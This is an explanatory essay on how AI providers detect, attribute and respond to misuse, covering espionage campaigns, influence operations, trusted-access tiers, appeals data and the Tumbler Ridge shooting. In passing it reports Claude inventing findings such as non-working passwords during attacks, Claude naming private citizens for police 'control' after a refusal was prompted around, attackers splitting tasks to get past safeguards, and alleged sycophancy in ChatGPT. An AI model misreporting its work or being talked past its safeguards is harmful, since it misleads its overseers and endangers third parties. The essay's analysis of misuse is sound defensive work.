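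Knowing when a banned user returned can narrow the search. Suppose investigators are confident that the user came back within a day and that only about 500 new accounts could be theirs. Each account then starts with odds of about 1 to 500, and the same evidence raises the odds to about 1 to 5, enough to justify a closer look. A user who waits several months would be harder to find because there are more new accounts to consider and the provider may have deleted the old conversations.

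Some users move to another provider, which can't recognise them unless it knows what the first one found. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before under the name "A2Z". OpenAI said Anthropic's detailed report made the connection possible.

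## Naming who is behind an operation

Investigators can link hundreds of accounts to one operation and still not know who runs it. Identifying a hacker's online name takes different evidence than identifying a government, and providers are much better placed to identify the online name.

### Personas, people, organisations and states

A persona is the identity an operator uses online, such as "JackPoterz", the handle of a Russian speaker in one of Anthropic's cases. Investigators can attribute activity to a persona by showing that the same handle, accounts and habits keep appearing together. To attribute the activity to a person, they also need evidence that links the handle to a real person, such as a payment or a CV, and a reason to rule out anyone else using the account.

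To attribute an operation to an organisation, investigators need signs of control, such as payroll records, contracts or a manager's instructions. Knowing where an operator works isn't enough, because people also commit crimes in their spare time. To accuse a state, investigators have to show that a government ordered, paid for or directed the work. Choosing targets that interest the government is weak evidence of this, since patriotic volunteers and contractors hoping for a sale might choose the same ones.

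In a September 2026 case, Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, but couldn't confirm who had paid for the work. Investigators connected the sites to a single Claude account, partly because the sites shared hosting and were all registered from France within ten weeks. Some of the articles might have served a customer with a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but Anthropic found no evidence that a government was involved.

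Providers often name the country an operation came from but not the person or organisation behind it. In OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025), the operators wrote in Chinese and worked mostly during mainland Chinese business hours. That is some evidence of where they were, but a criminal, a company or a spy agency could keep those hours. OpenAI was a little more specific about the accounts that complained about data centres and electricity prices, which it thought were probably run by a social media team at a private Chinese technology company, according to Tom's Hardware.

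In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree. They divide it into tactical questions about how an attack happened, operational questions about what the attackers were doing overall, and strategic questions about who was responsible and why. Technical specialists can answer many of the tactical questions, but the strategic ones also require knowledge of politics and the suspected government.

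As with chains of linked accounts, each step towards a sponsor adds uncertainty. In an invented example, an investigator is 95% sure that some accounts form one operation. If they do, the investigator is 90% sure that a particular company runs it, and if that is also right, 80% sure that a government hired the company. The probability that the government is behind the accounts in this way is:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.68

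The investigator could reasonably ban the accounts on this evidence, but has nearly a one in three chance of being wrong about the whole chain.

### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence agencies follow a standard called Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which gives fixed meanings to words of probability.

| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
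| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Under this standard, the government's involvement in the invented example is "likely".

Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes the quality of the evidence. In their 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US election, the agencies explained that high confidence generally means good information from multiple sources, though the judgement can still be wrong. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary or the sources are doubtful. An analyst with one plausible but anonymous tip might call something likely but have low confidence in that estimate. Under ICD 203, analysts should not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Analysts must also separate the information they have from their assumptions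 and judgements.

The directive doesn't bind companies, so a reader can't assume that "very likely" in an OpenAI report means 80–95%. "Consistent with" is the hardest phrase to interpret. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian campaign that "appeared consistent with an operation run by a marketing company". That wording rules out very little, since a government office that copied commercial methods could look the same.

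### What providers see and what they miss

An AI model provider may see an operation's plans and drafts, while social media companies usually see propaganda once it is circulating. OpenAI found a Chinese operation that posted short comments on X and placed long articles on Latin American news sites. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, said the company couldn't have connected the comments to the articles without seeing how the operators used AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025).

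Operators also use AI for office work. Those in OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) used it to draft internal performance reviews, and one user mentioned working for a Chinese propaganda department. In a case from OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), operators had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed their security concerns. These documents are useful because the operators wrote them for colleagues, and they can show who gives the orders.

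But users lie to models too, especially when a lie might get them help. The hackers in Anthropic's best-known espionage case told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms. An investigator should therefore ask what a user stood to gain from a statement. A user might lie about their job title to persuade a model to attack a server, but would have little reason to lie about a pay scale.

Providers generally don't have the victims' logs, other companies' records or intercepted messages. Intelligence agencies can get evidence that no provider could get from API traffic. In 2018 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of Cozy Bear, another name for Midnight Blizzard, and into a security camera that showed who entered the hackers' room.

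Outside researchers can supply some of the information that providers lack. INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence, tipped off Anthropic about a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic who was producing propaganda for a local radio station. The operator had used Claude to write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, an influence organisation that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group and reportedly came under the control of Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

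The researchers also confirmed the identities of the people involved. Their findings weren't completely independent of Anthropic's, because the tip had started Anthropic's inquiry. But the researchers had evidence that didn't come from conversations with Claude. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes invoices they found showing that Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions.

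### GTG-1002 and the missing indicators

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and labelled GTG-1002. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They split the attacks into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

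From the requests, the tools Claude used and the speed of the activity, Anthropic inferred that Claude had done 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose targets and approved important steps. But Claude often overstated its findings during the attack and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. A transcript that records a successful theft therefore needs checking, preferably against the victim's logs.

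Anthropic's full report calls GTG-1002 a Chinese state-sponsored group without qualification, while its shorter summary makes the same judgement with "high confidence". Neither document explains what connected the hackers to China or its government. The hackers sorted stolen data by its intelligence value and apparently passed their access to other teams. This behaviour would fit espionage by many countries.

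Anthropic also described the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated. Those traits might once have suggested a state, but Anthropic warned in the same report that less experienced groups could now carry out attacks on this scale. The attribution to a state looks weaker if it relied heavily on the group's sophistication. Anthropic may have had better evidence, such as network records, that it kept private.

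Outsiders could check almost none of this. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had published none of the indicators of compromise, such as fingerprints of the attackers' files, that security companies routinely provide. Without them, potential victims couldn't look for GTG-1002, and other investigators couldn't compare its servers with those of known Chinese groups. Rid and Buchanan had argued a decade earlier that publishing more detail makes an attribution more credible and lets outsiders improve it.

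The complaint seems fair, although indicators alone would not have proved Chinese sponsorship. The hackers relied mostly on open-source tools that many others use, so fingerprints of those tools would have had limited value. The addresses of their servers would have been more useful, but someone would still have had to connect those servers to the Chinese government.

Anthropic made one visible correction, on a different point. It had written in its summary that Claude made thousands of requests per second, and the next day it changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second".

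Anthropic doesn't appear to have directly answered the complaint about indicators. It said in the original report that it had notified authorities and industry partners, so some defenders may have received the evidence privately. Its September 2026 report does include indicators for several hacking groups.

### GTG-20006 and Midnight Blizzard

GTG-20006 is one of the groups with published indicators. Anthropic saw the group's members plan or carry out operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They copied the mailboxes of at least two drone-component manufacturers and exported Russian and Ukrainian conversations from victims' WhatsApp accounts. They also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, so they could send malware to selected guests.

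Anthropic inferred Russian state involvement from the targets and methods. It pointed to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments have attributed to the SVR. The targets, particularly the interest in military drones and Ukrainian officials, fit that explanation well. But Anthropic's phrase "consistent with public reporting" leaves it unclear how much of the evidence was its own. If its investigators used earlier reports to recognise the group, their agreement with those reports adds little evidence.

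Microsoft had described the hotel attacks separately in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch. This helps corroborate that somebody was using the method, because Microsoft can study malware and attacks on its own products, while Anthropic sees the work done with Claude. But Anthropic linked the two reports through the method, which other groups could copy, so the link isn't the same as both companies independently identifying the same hackers.

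Outsiders can check more here than in the GTG-1002 case. Anthropic named the group's malware, including PowerChrome and Shadow C2, so security companies can compare it with samples from their own investigations. If they found the same malware on servers used in known Midnight Blizzard attacks, the attribution would be stronger.

The group's use of AI limits how long some of these clues last. Its agents watched for security products that recognised the malware, then rebuilt it until those products no longer recognised it. A file fingerprint from June may therefore be useless for blocking an attack in July, though it can still help a victim find the June attack in old records.

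### GTG-10007 and the two students

In the GTG-10007 case, Anthropic got closer to identifying individuals than to identifying a sponsor. GTG-10007 was the Chinese-speaking group whose agents searched security equipment for unknown flaws. The group targeted about 50 organisations and took student data from an education-technology company. Its agents also collected publicly available military documents and regional defence news.

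Anthropic judged that the operators probably lived in Changsha, in China's Hunan province. It identified two of them as computing undergraduates at a university in the province. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic didn't explain how it knew this. One guess is that the details came from the conversations, since job applicants often paste their CVs into chatbots.

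The student's past internship and future job interview do not show that Sangfor or QiAnXin was involved, and Anthropic did not accuse either company of running the operation.

The evidence about a state sponsor is mixed. Anthropic called the operation espionage, and the documents the operators collected matched the priorities of state intelligence. Their automated reconnaissance covered foreign governments in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. But they directed their hands-on intrusions only at victims inside China, which would be an odd choice for a foreign intelligence service. They might have been working for a contractor, practising for future jobs or doing several kinds of work at once. Anthropic did not name a government agency or employer behind them in its account.

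Others dropped some of that caution when they retold the story. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* refers to two Chinese undergraduates who "ran an automated exploit foundry". Anthropic had said only that two of the operators were undergraduates. Later, the article more accurately describes them as responsible for part of the work.

Anthropic published no indicators for this group, so outsiders can't easily test the identification. But the company gave enough personal detail that classmates might try to guess who the students were. A wrong guess could hurt someone uninvolved in the hacking, who would have no published evidence to dispute.

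### Dark Clark and the reports to the boss

OpenAI's "Dark Clark" case, from October 2026, shows how much an operation's own reports can reveal. The operators, who ran the Russian campaign mentioned earlier with the fake research centre in Latin America, prompted ChatGPT mainly in Russian and hid their location with VPNs. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI didn't see them create campaign material.

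The centre called itself the Social Research Center and claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, didn't exist. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) explains how OpenAI concluded that the operators controlled the centre. The operators' reports discussed wage scales and hiring and firing decisions, which ordinary employees or outside observers would be unlikely to make. This is stronger evidence of control than a shared political message would be.

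The reports are much less reliable about what the operators achieved. In one, the operators claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as education officials and emailed schools in Lima, telling them to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as Nazi. They also claimed that some schools complied and sent back photographs.

OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, and at least one included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The stories were real, but that doesn't prove the operators placed them. OpenAI warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. They had a reason to exaggerate, since their superior presumably decided whether to keep funding them.

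The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which later circulated, Antoniuk reported. If a script appears in an account before anyone publishes the recording, the account's user probably had something to do with the fake. That is better evidence than a later claim of credit, which could come from anyone who had read the news.

Boasting also complicates the link to Politology. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation. They also claimed responsibility for activities that others had already linked to it, including anti-government graffiti in Buenos Aires and a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. These claims would be good evidence if true, but a rival group trying to impress the same customer might also study Politology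 closely and take credit for its work.

OpenAI could not tell whether Politology was responsible for Dark Clark, and did not name a Russian agency. Forbidden Stories, a journalists' network, reported in February 2026 that the SVR had taken over Politology. Even if that report is entirely right, it implicates the SVR in Dark Clark only if Politology ran the operation.

Outsiders could check several of the effects. The centre had published more than 60 articles, and the Bolivian government had denied the claim in a fake recording that it was about to shut off water to La Paz. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, noted that the operators' updates to their bosses gave information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. But only OpenAI and those it shares the updates with can read them. Journalists could look for independent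 evidence by asking the centre's former staff who paid them.

### False flags and fading clues

In a false flag operation, attackers plant evidence that implicates someone else. Hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea used malware with features copied from a North Korean group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that one of these features was forged, and the US later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

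A provider can sometimes see an operator creating a false flag. In August 2026, OpenAI found that the Russian operators who promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel, had told ChatGPT to hide linguistic clues that they were Russian. Investigators could read that instruction even though the finished text would have contained no such clues.

An operator could also try to mislead the provider by making false statements in prompts, but keeping this up through months of drafts, budgets and messages to colleagues would be much harder. The performance reviews in Sneer Review therefore suggest an organised workplace more reliably than one user's remark about a propaganda department identifies that workplace.

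AI has weakened several older clues besides skill. A model can now correct the clumsy English that used to suggest a foreign author. Methods are also less revealing, because unrelated hackers may behave alike if they use the same agent framework, such as PentAGI, which anyone can download to automate much of an attack. The two students' group used one automated workflow to find more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month, an output that investigators might once have taken as a sign of a well-funded state laboratory.

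Anthropic now considers intent the main difference between state hackers and others. Prompts can help reveal intent, but one of the easiest ways for other hackers to imitate a state is to choose victims a state would target. Records of payments and management are probably more reliable because they show who controls the work, regardless of the operators' skill.

### How much proof each decision needs

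A provider doesn't need the same proof to refuse a request as to accuse a government. One way to compare them is to weigh the benefit of acting correctly, B, against the harm of acting by mistake, C. If p is the probability that the provider is right, acting is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. This gives a minimum probability:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

A provider can't use one standard of confidence for every decision, because the harm of being wrong and the benefit of being right vary. If correctly blocking a dangerous request does nine times as much good as wrongly blocking a harmless one does damage, the provider should block any request with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If falsely accusing a state would do nine times as much harm as a correct accusation does good, the provider should be more than 90% sure before making one. These ratios are invented for illustration,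 and real harms are hard to put on one scale.

What the provider has to prove also changes.

| Decision | What the evidence should show | What can remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Block a request | The answer could plausibly cause serious harm | Who sent the request |
| Ban an account or cluster | The activity broke the rules, and each account took part | The operator's name, employer and sponsor |
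| Refer a person to the police | There is a serious concern, and this person probably wrote the messages | Any employer or sponsor |
| Accuse a state | The accounts belong together, and a government directed the people using them | The individual operators' names |

A block needs the least proof because the user can usually try again or explain the purpose. A ban does more damage, particularly to a business that depends on the model, so the provider should have evidence about each account and not only about the group. The provider still doesn't need to know who the operator is. In all four cases, the conduct the providers described would justify a ban whoever was responsible.

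A referral to the police needs stronger evidence of identity because they may question or search the person named. If someone stole the API key, naming the registered customer could send the police to the victim's address. When someone may be about to die, a provider might reasonably act on weaker evidence if it tells the police how uncertain the identification is.

A provider that publicly accuses a state should have evidence from more than one independent source and publish enough for others to test the main steps. OpenAI met this standard when it held back on Dark Clark, because it had good evidence of a Russian-run front but not of which organisation ran it. Anthropic's evidence on GTG-20006 comes closer to supporting a state attribution, because outsiders can compare its indicators with their own records. The published evidence on GTG-1002 falls well short of the standard, so readers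 have to decide how far to trust Anthropic's "high confidence".

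## Choosing a response

Providers have many options short of a ban. Milder responses are quick and easy to undo, but a determined user can often get around them. More severe responses are harder to evade but do more damage when the provider is wrong.

### From a blocked answer to a ban

The mildest option is to change or stop a single answer. If a classifier flags a likely request for spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, and in a few cases it stops Claude from replying. Software has to decide within seconds, usually from one conversation. Blocked users can rephrase the question, whether or not they mean harm. For example, Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest for a user linked to the Chinese police, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control".

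A warning suits someone who may not have known the rules. It does little harm to an innocent user, but a criminal who receives one learns that the provider has noticed the misuse.

Providers can also disable a single tool for an account. Before Anthropic released the version of Claude that could operate a computer, it built a way to switch that tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. Switching off a tool requires evidence about the account's behaviour over time, and a mistake could break a product that depends on it.

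Identity checks take longer, but a provider can require them of everyone without needing a reason to suspect anyone. OpenAI announced that organisations would have to verify their identity before using its latest models. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that developers would need a government photo ID from a permitted country, which would shut out honest developers from other countries. The checks make it harder to replace a banned account, though criminals can use other people's identities. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, tricked victims into completing genuine identity checks and then used the verified sessions.

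Before banning an account or a whole cluster, a provider needs the evidence set out earlier and, except in the clearest cases, a person to review it. Stolen keys call for a different response. GTG-50020 took several providers' API keys from one AI vendor and automatically switched its attacks to them. Banning the vendor would have punished the victim, while cancelling the key and telling its owner would have stopped the thief just as quickly.

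### Ban now or keep watching

An immediate ban protects potential victims, but it also shows the people behind the misuse which accounts the provider has found, possibly before investigators have found the rest.

Suppose a fraud ring harms two people a day, and investigators have found a fifth of its accounts. Banning those accounts now would stop the ring for three days and spare six people. If investigators watch for five days first, they might find nearly all the accounts and stop the ring for 30 days, sparing 60 people. Waiting could therefore spare far more people, but the provider would knowingly leave six people unprotected for a benefit it can only guess at. If the ring has reserve accounts elsewhere and recovers in three days anyway, waiting spares no more people than an immediate ban.

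Hacking usually leaves too little time for days of watching. In one case Anthropic investigated, criminals linked to ShinyHunters went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. GTG-50020 attacked roughly thirty AI companies in four days, so a five-day watch would have lasted longer than the whole campaign. Propaganda can leave more time. A Kenyan operator had Claude write batches of exactly 50 tweets that were meant to look like spontaneous public opinion. Anthropic found no sign that they reached any real people, so a few more days of watching would probably have hurt nobody.

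Providers can also act in stages. In the GTG-1002 espionage case, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. This limits the harm, though the operators learn from each ban. Most of Anthropic's September 2026 cases don't include both the date investigators first noticed the operation and the date they stopped it, so outsiders can't work out how long victims remained exposed.

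### Where banned users go

Many operators already have other accounts to use when one is banned. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news supporting the Awami League, a party that had lost power. Anthropic expected the operator to return after the ban, so it designed its detection to look for the operation's habits as well as its accounts. Alibaba's pool of replacement accounts is a much larger example of the same problem.

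Other users settle for a weaker model, as Zhipu's employees and the bird-flu researcher did. This is still a partial success for the provider if the weaker model gives less dangerous help.

OpenAI warned in February 2026 that an operation may use different companies' models for different parts of its work. Losing access to one model may then interrupt the operation only briefly. Anthropic learned of the Kenyan operator through a tip from OpenAI about a banned user who had returned to OpenAI's own service. That shows the operator used both companies' models, but not that OpenAI's ban caused the move to Claude.

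A ban can also come too late. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's use of Claude for design work, but the finished platform kept running because it was on the agency's own machines and used a locally installed AI model.

These cases can't show how often bans fail, because providers know which banned users they caught again but rarely learn which ones gave up. The cases also leave out users who returned undetected.

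### Trusted access for people with dangerous jobs

Strict safeguards also block people whose work is to prevent attacks. The leading models were refusing requests from many security specialists at high rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic now verify these specialists and relax some safeguards for them. Vetting lowers the base rate of misuse in the group, so the provider can screen their requests less strictly.

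OpenAI introduced its two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Anthropic's three tiers come from the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, checking code, responding to attacks | Not stated |
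| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests and research into software flaws | Not stated |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Similar to Daybreak Blue | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and building attack tools | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids | None; reviewed with the US government |

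Applicants have to prove more as the risk rises. An individual applying to Anthropic shows a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access but has no industry accreditation or similar credential needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services, and evidence of recent work. A talented newcomer could easily fall short of these requirements.

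OpenAI also offers less to independent researchers, who can normally join only Blue. It reserves reduced refusals on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, for organisations with Red.

A trusted account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, and Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore set security conditions. Individuals in OpenAI's programme need a physical security key, and existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. Those who don't comply keep access to ChatGPT but return to standard safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic requires members to replace API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen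 key would soon stop working. From 15 December, even Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys.

Some safeguards still apply after approval. Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities at every tier, and it can withdraw access at any time if it sees a breach. It also requires members to let it retain their data, except for organisations with an exemption for internal work. The retained data gives investigators a record to check if a vetted customer turns out to be dishonest.

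Some people need the results of dangerous work but don't need direct access to the model. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic describes a service that scans a customer's code with its Mythos model and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. The customer can't ask Mythos to write an attack. This is less flexible than direct access but requires much less trust in the customer.

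### What companies tell each other

Companies share information directly, as OpenAI did in the Kenyan case, or through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats against models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm (*FMF Information Sharing*).

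The members have since shared information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were also using the Forum to detect illicit distillation. By September, they had been working together on safety for several weeks, according to an OpenAI executive at a briefing covered in Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026).

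A romance-scam network that pays for its accounts and uses the model in ordinary ways doesn't obviously fit any of the Forum's categories, so warning other companies about it may depend on investigators contacting each other directly. The Forum planned to try sharing information with AI companies outside its membership. It hasn't published how many warnings its members exchange or how many lead to a ban.

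US competition law may also discourage sharing. An agreement among rivals to refuse the same customer could look like an illegal boycott. US authorities said in 2014 that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break the law, but they made an exception for information that might reveal business details or affect prices. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that this exception has made AI companies cautious. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, asked for clearer guidance when he testified to Congress in June (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026).

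A bill introduced in July would protect the sharing of information about specified AI security risks, including theft and distillation by foreign adversaries. Schnabel and Crane support the bill in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) as a way to stop competition law from deterring legitimate cooperation. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action and would bear the burden of proof. Price-fixing and boycotts would remain illegal.

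Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly links a customer to a criminal group and the others ban that customer without checking, the customer loses access to several models at once. Anthropic ran its own investigation of OpenAI's tip about Kenya before removing the account. This took more work than copying a blocklist, but it gave Anthropic a chance to catch an error.

### Mistaken bans and appeals

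Anthropic's half-yearly counts give some idea of how often it bans the wrong people. It banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and about ten times as many in the first half of 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 3% |
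| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold, but successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more willing to reverse a ban. The mix of bans may also have changed, since Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists both repeated misuse and opening an account from an unsupported country as reasons for a ban.

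The 42,000 reversals are probably an undercount of the mistakes, because some wrongly banned users don't appeal and some valid appeals may fail. But the true number is probably far below the 1.2 million or so that would result from applying the 11% appeal success rate to all 11.4 million bans, because someone who has lost years of work has more reason to appeal than someone who created a thousand accounts with a script.

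Banned users of Anthropic's individual plans can still log in to export their data, which makes a ban less harmful. But a business whose product runs on Claude needs access to the model, and it may lose its customers before an appeal succeeds.

There is little public evidence about businesses cut off because of their own users. A post on the developer site dev.to, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, cites reports of a company losing access across its whole organisation, but these reports are weak evidence of how often such bans happen or why. Anthropic's totals don't separate businesses from individuals. If the language-tutoring company lost its account because of one abusive learner, the total might rise by only one even though ten thousand people would lose their tutor.

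## Deciding whether to tell the authorities

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier but hadn't told the police.

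Banning an account can stop a scammer from using a model, but it does little to prevent a physical attack. When a user may be planning violence, the provider also has to decide whether to warn anyone outside the company, usually without knowing if the user is serious.

### What OpenAI decided in June 2025

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described how the company handled the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. Osman (2026) writes in *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* that the messages reportedly described scenarios involving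 gun violence.

A threshold based on planning can miss people who talk about violence but keep their plans to themselves. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria so that it can refer users to the authorities even if they never mention a target, a method or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

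OpenAI still describes its test as "an imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. But the attack came about eight months after the ban, so if that account would now qualify, OpenAI must be interpreting "imminent" quite loosely. It has explained the test only in general terms, so outsiders can't easily predict which users it would report.

According to the letter, OpenAI began revising its criteria "several months ago", probably before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had already banned. Checking those accounts against the new criteria would have taken a lot of work, but it might have led OpenAI to warn the police before the shooting.

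OpenAI also missed Van Rootselaar's second account, despite having a system to recognise banned users who returned. It found the account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public, and then reported it to the police. It promised to improve that system, to check periodically whether its automated screens use the right thresholds for violence, and to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account.

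### The lawsuits and the duty to warn

The people suing OpenAI describe the June 2025 decision differently. They allege that two employees who reviewed the account believed Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected this advice, and that one phone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the attack (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). No court has tested these allegations.

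By 19 November, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits in a California federal court over the shooting. British Columbia and the local school board filed theirs on 21 September. They want OpenAI to cover public costs such as policing, health care and a replacement school, but have not named a sum. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) found that their eight claims match the first eight in a suit that a victim's family filed in April. The match shows that the lawyers share a legal theory, but it adds no evidence.

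The central claim relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. In 1969, a student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the student. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her about two months later. The court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a victim they could reasonably identify.

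No court has applied this duty to an AI company. American law doesn't usually require anyone to protect strangers from a third person, and *Tarasoff* made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the school, argues that ChatGPT had a similar relationship with some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games.

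Even if the court accepts the comparison with a therapist, the plaintiffs may have to show that the conversations pointed to an identifiable victim. They would also have to show that a warning would probably have prevented the killings. In *Tarasoff*, the police received a warning and the student still killed Tatiana Tarasoff, which is a reason for doubt, but the RCMP would have had about eight months to act.

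Another claim, which doesn't depend on the comparison, alleges that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, then did so carelessly. Sharma notes that this claim may depend on whether the authorities or the public relied on OpenAI's promises. If it succeeds, an unwelcome side effect could be that providers who promise less monitoring face less risk of a lawsuit.

The suits also blame what ChatGPT wrote, alleging, for example, that OpenAI designed it to agree with users and keep them talking. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the shooter's ChatGPT conversations be released on 8 December, with some narrow redactions and without those about making explosives or other weapons (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The records should help outsiders judge whether OpenAI's reviewers had enough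 evidence to call the police.

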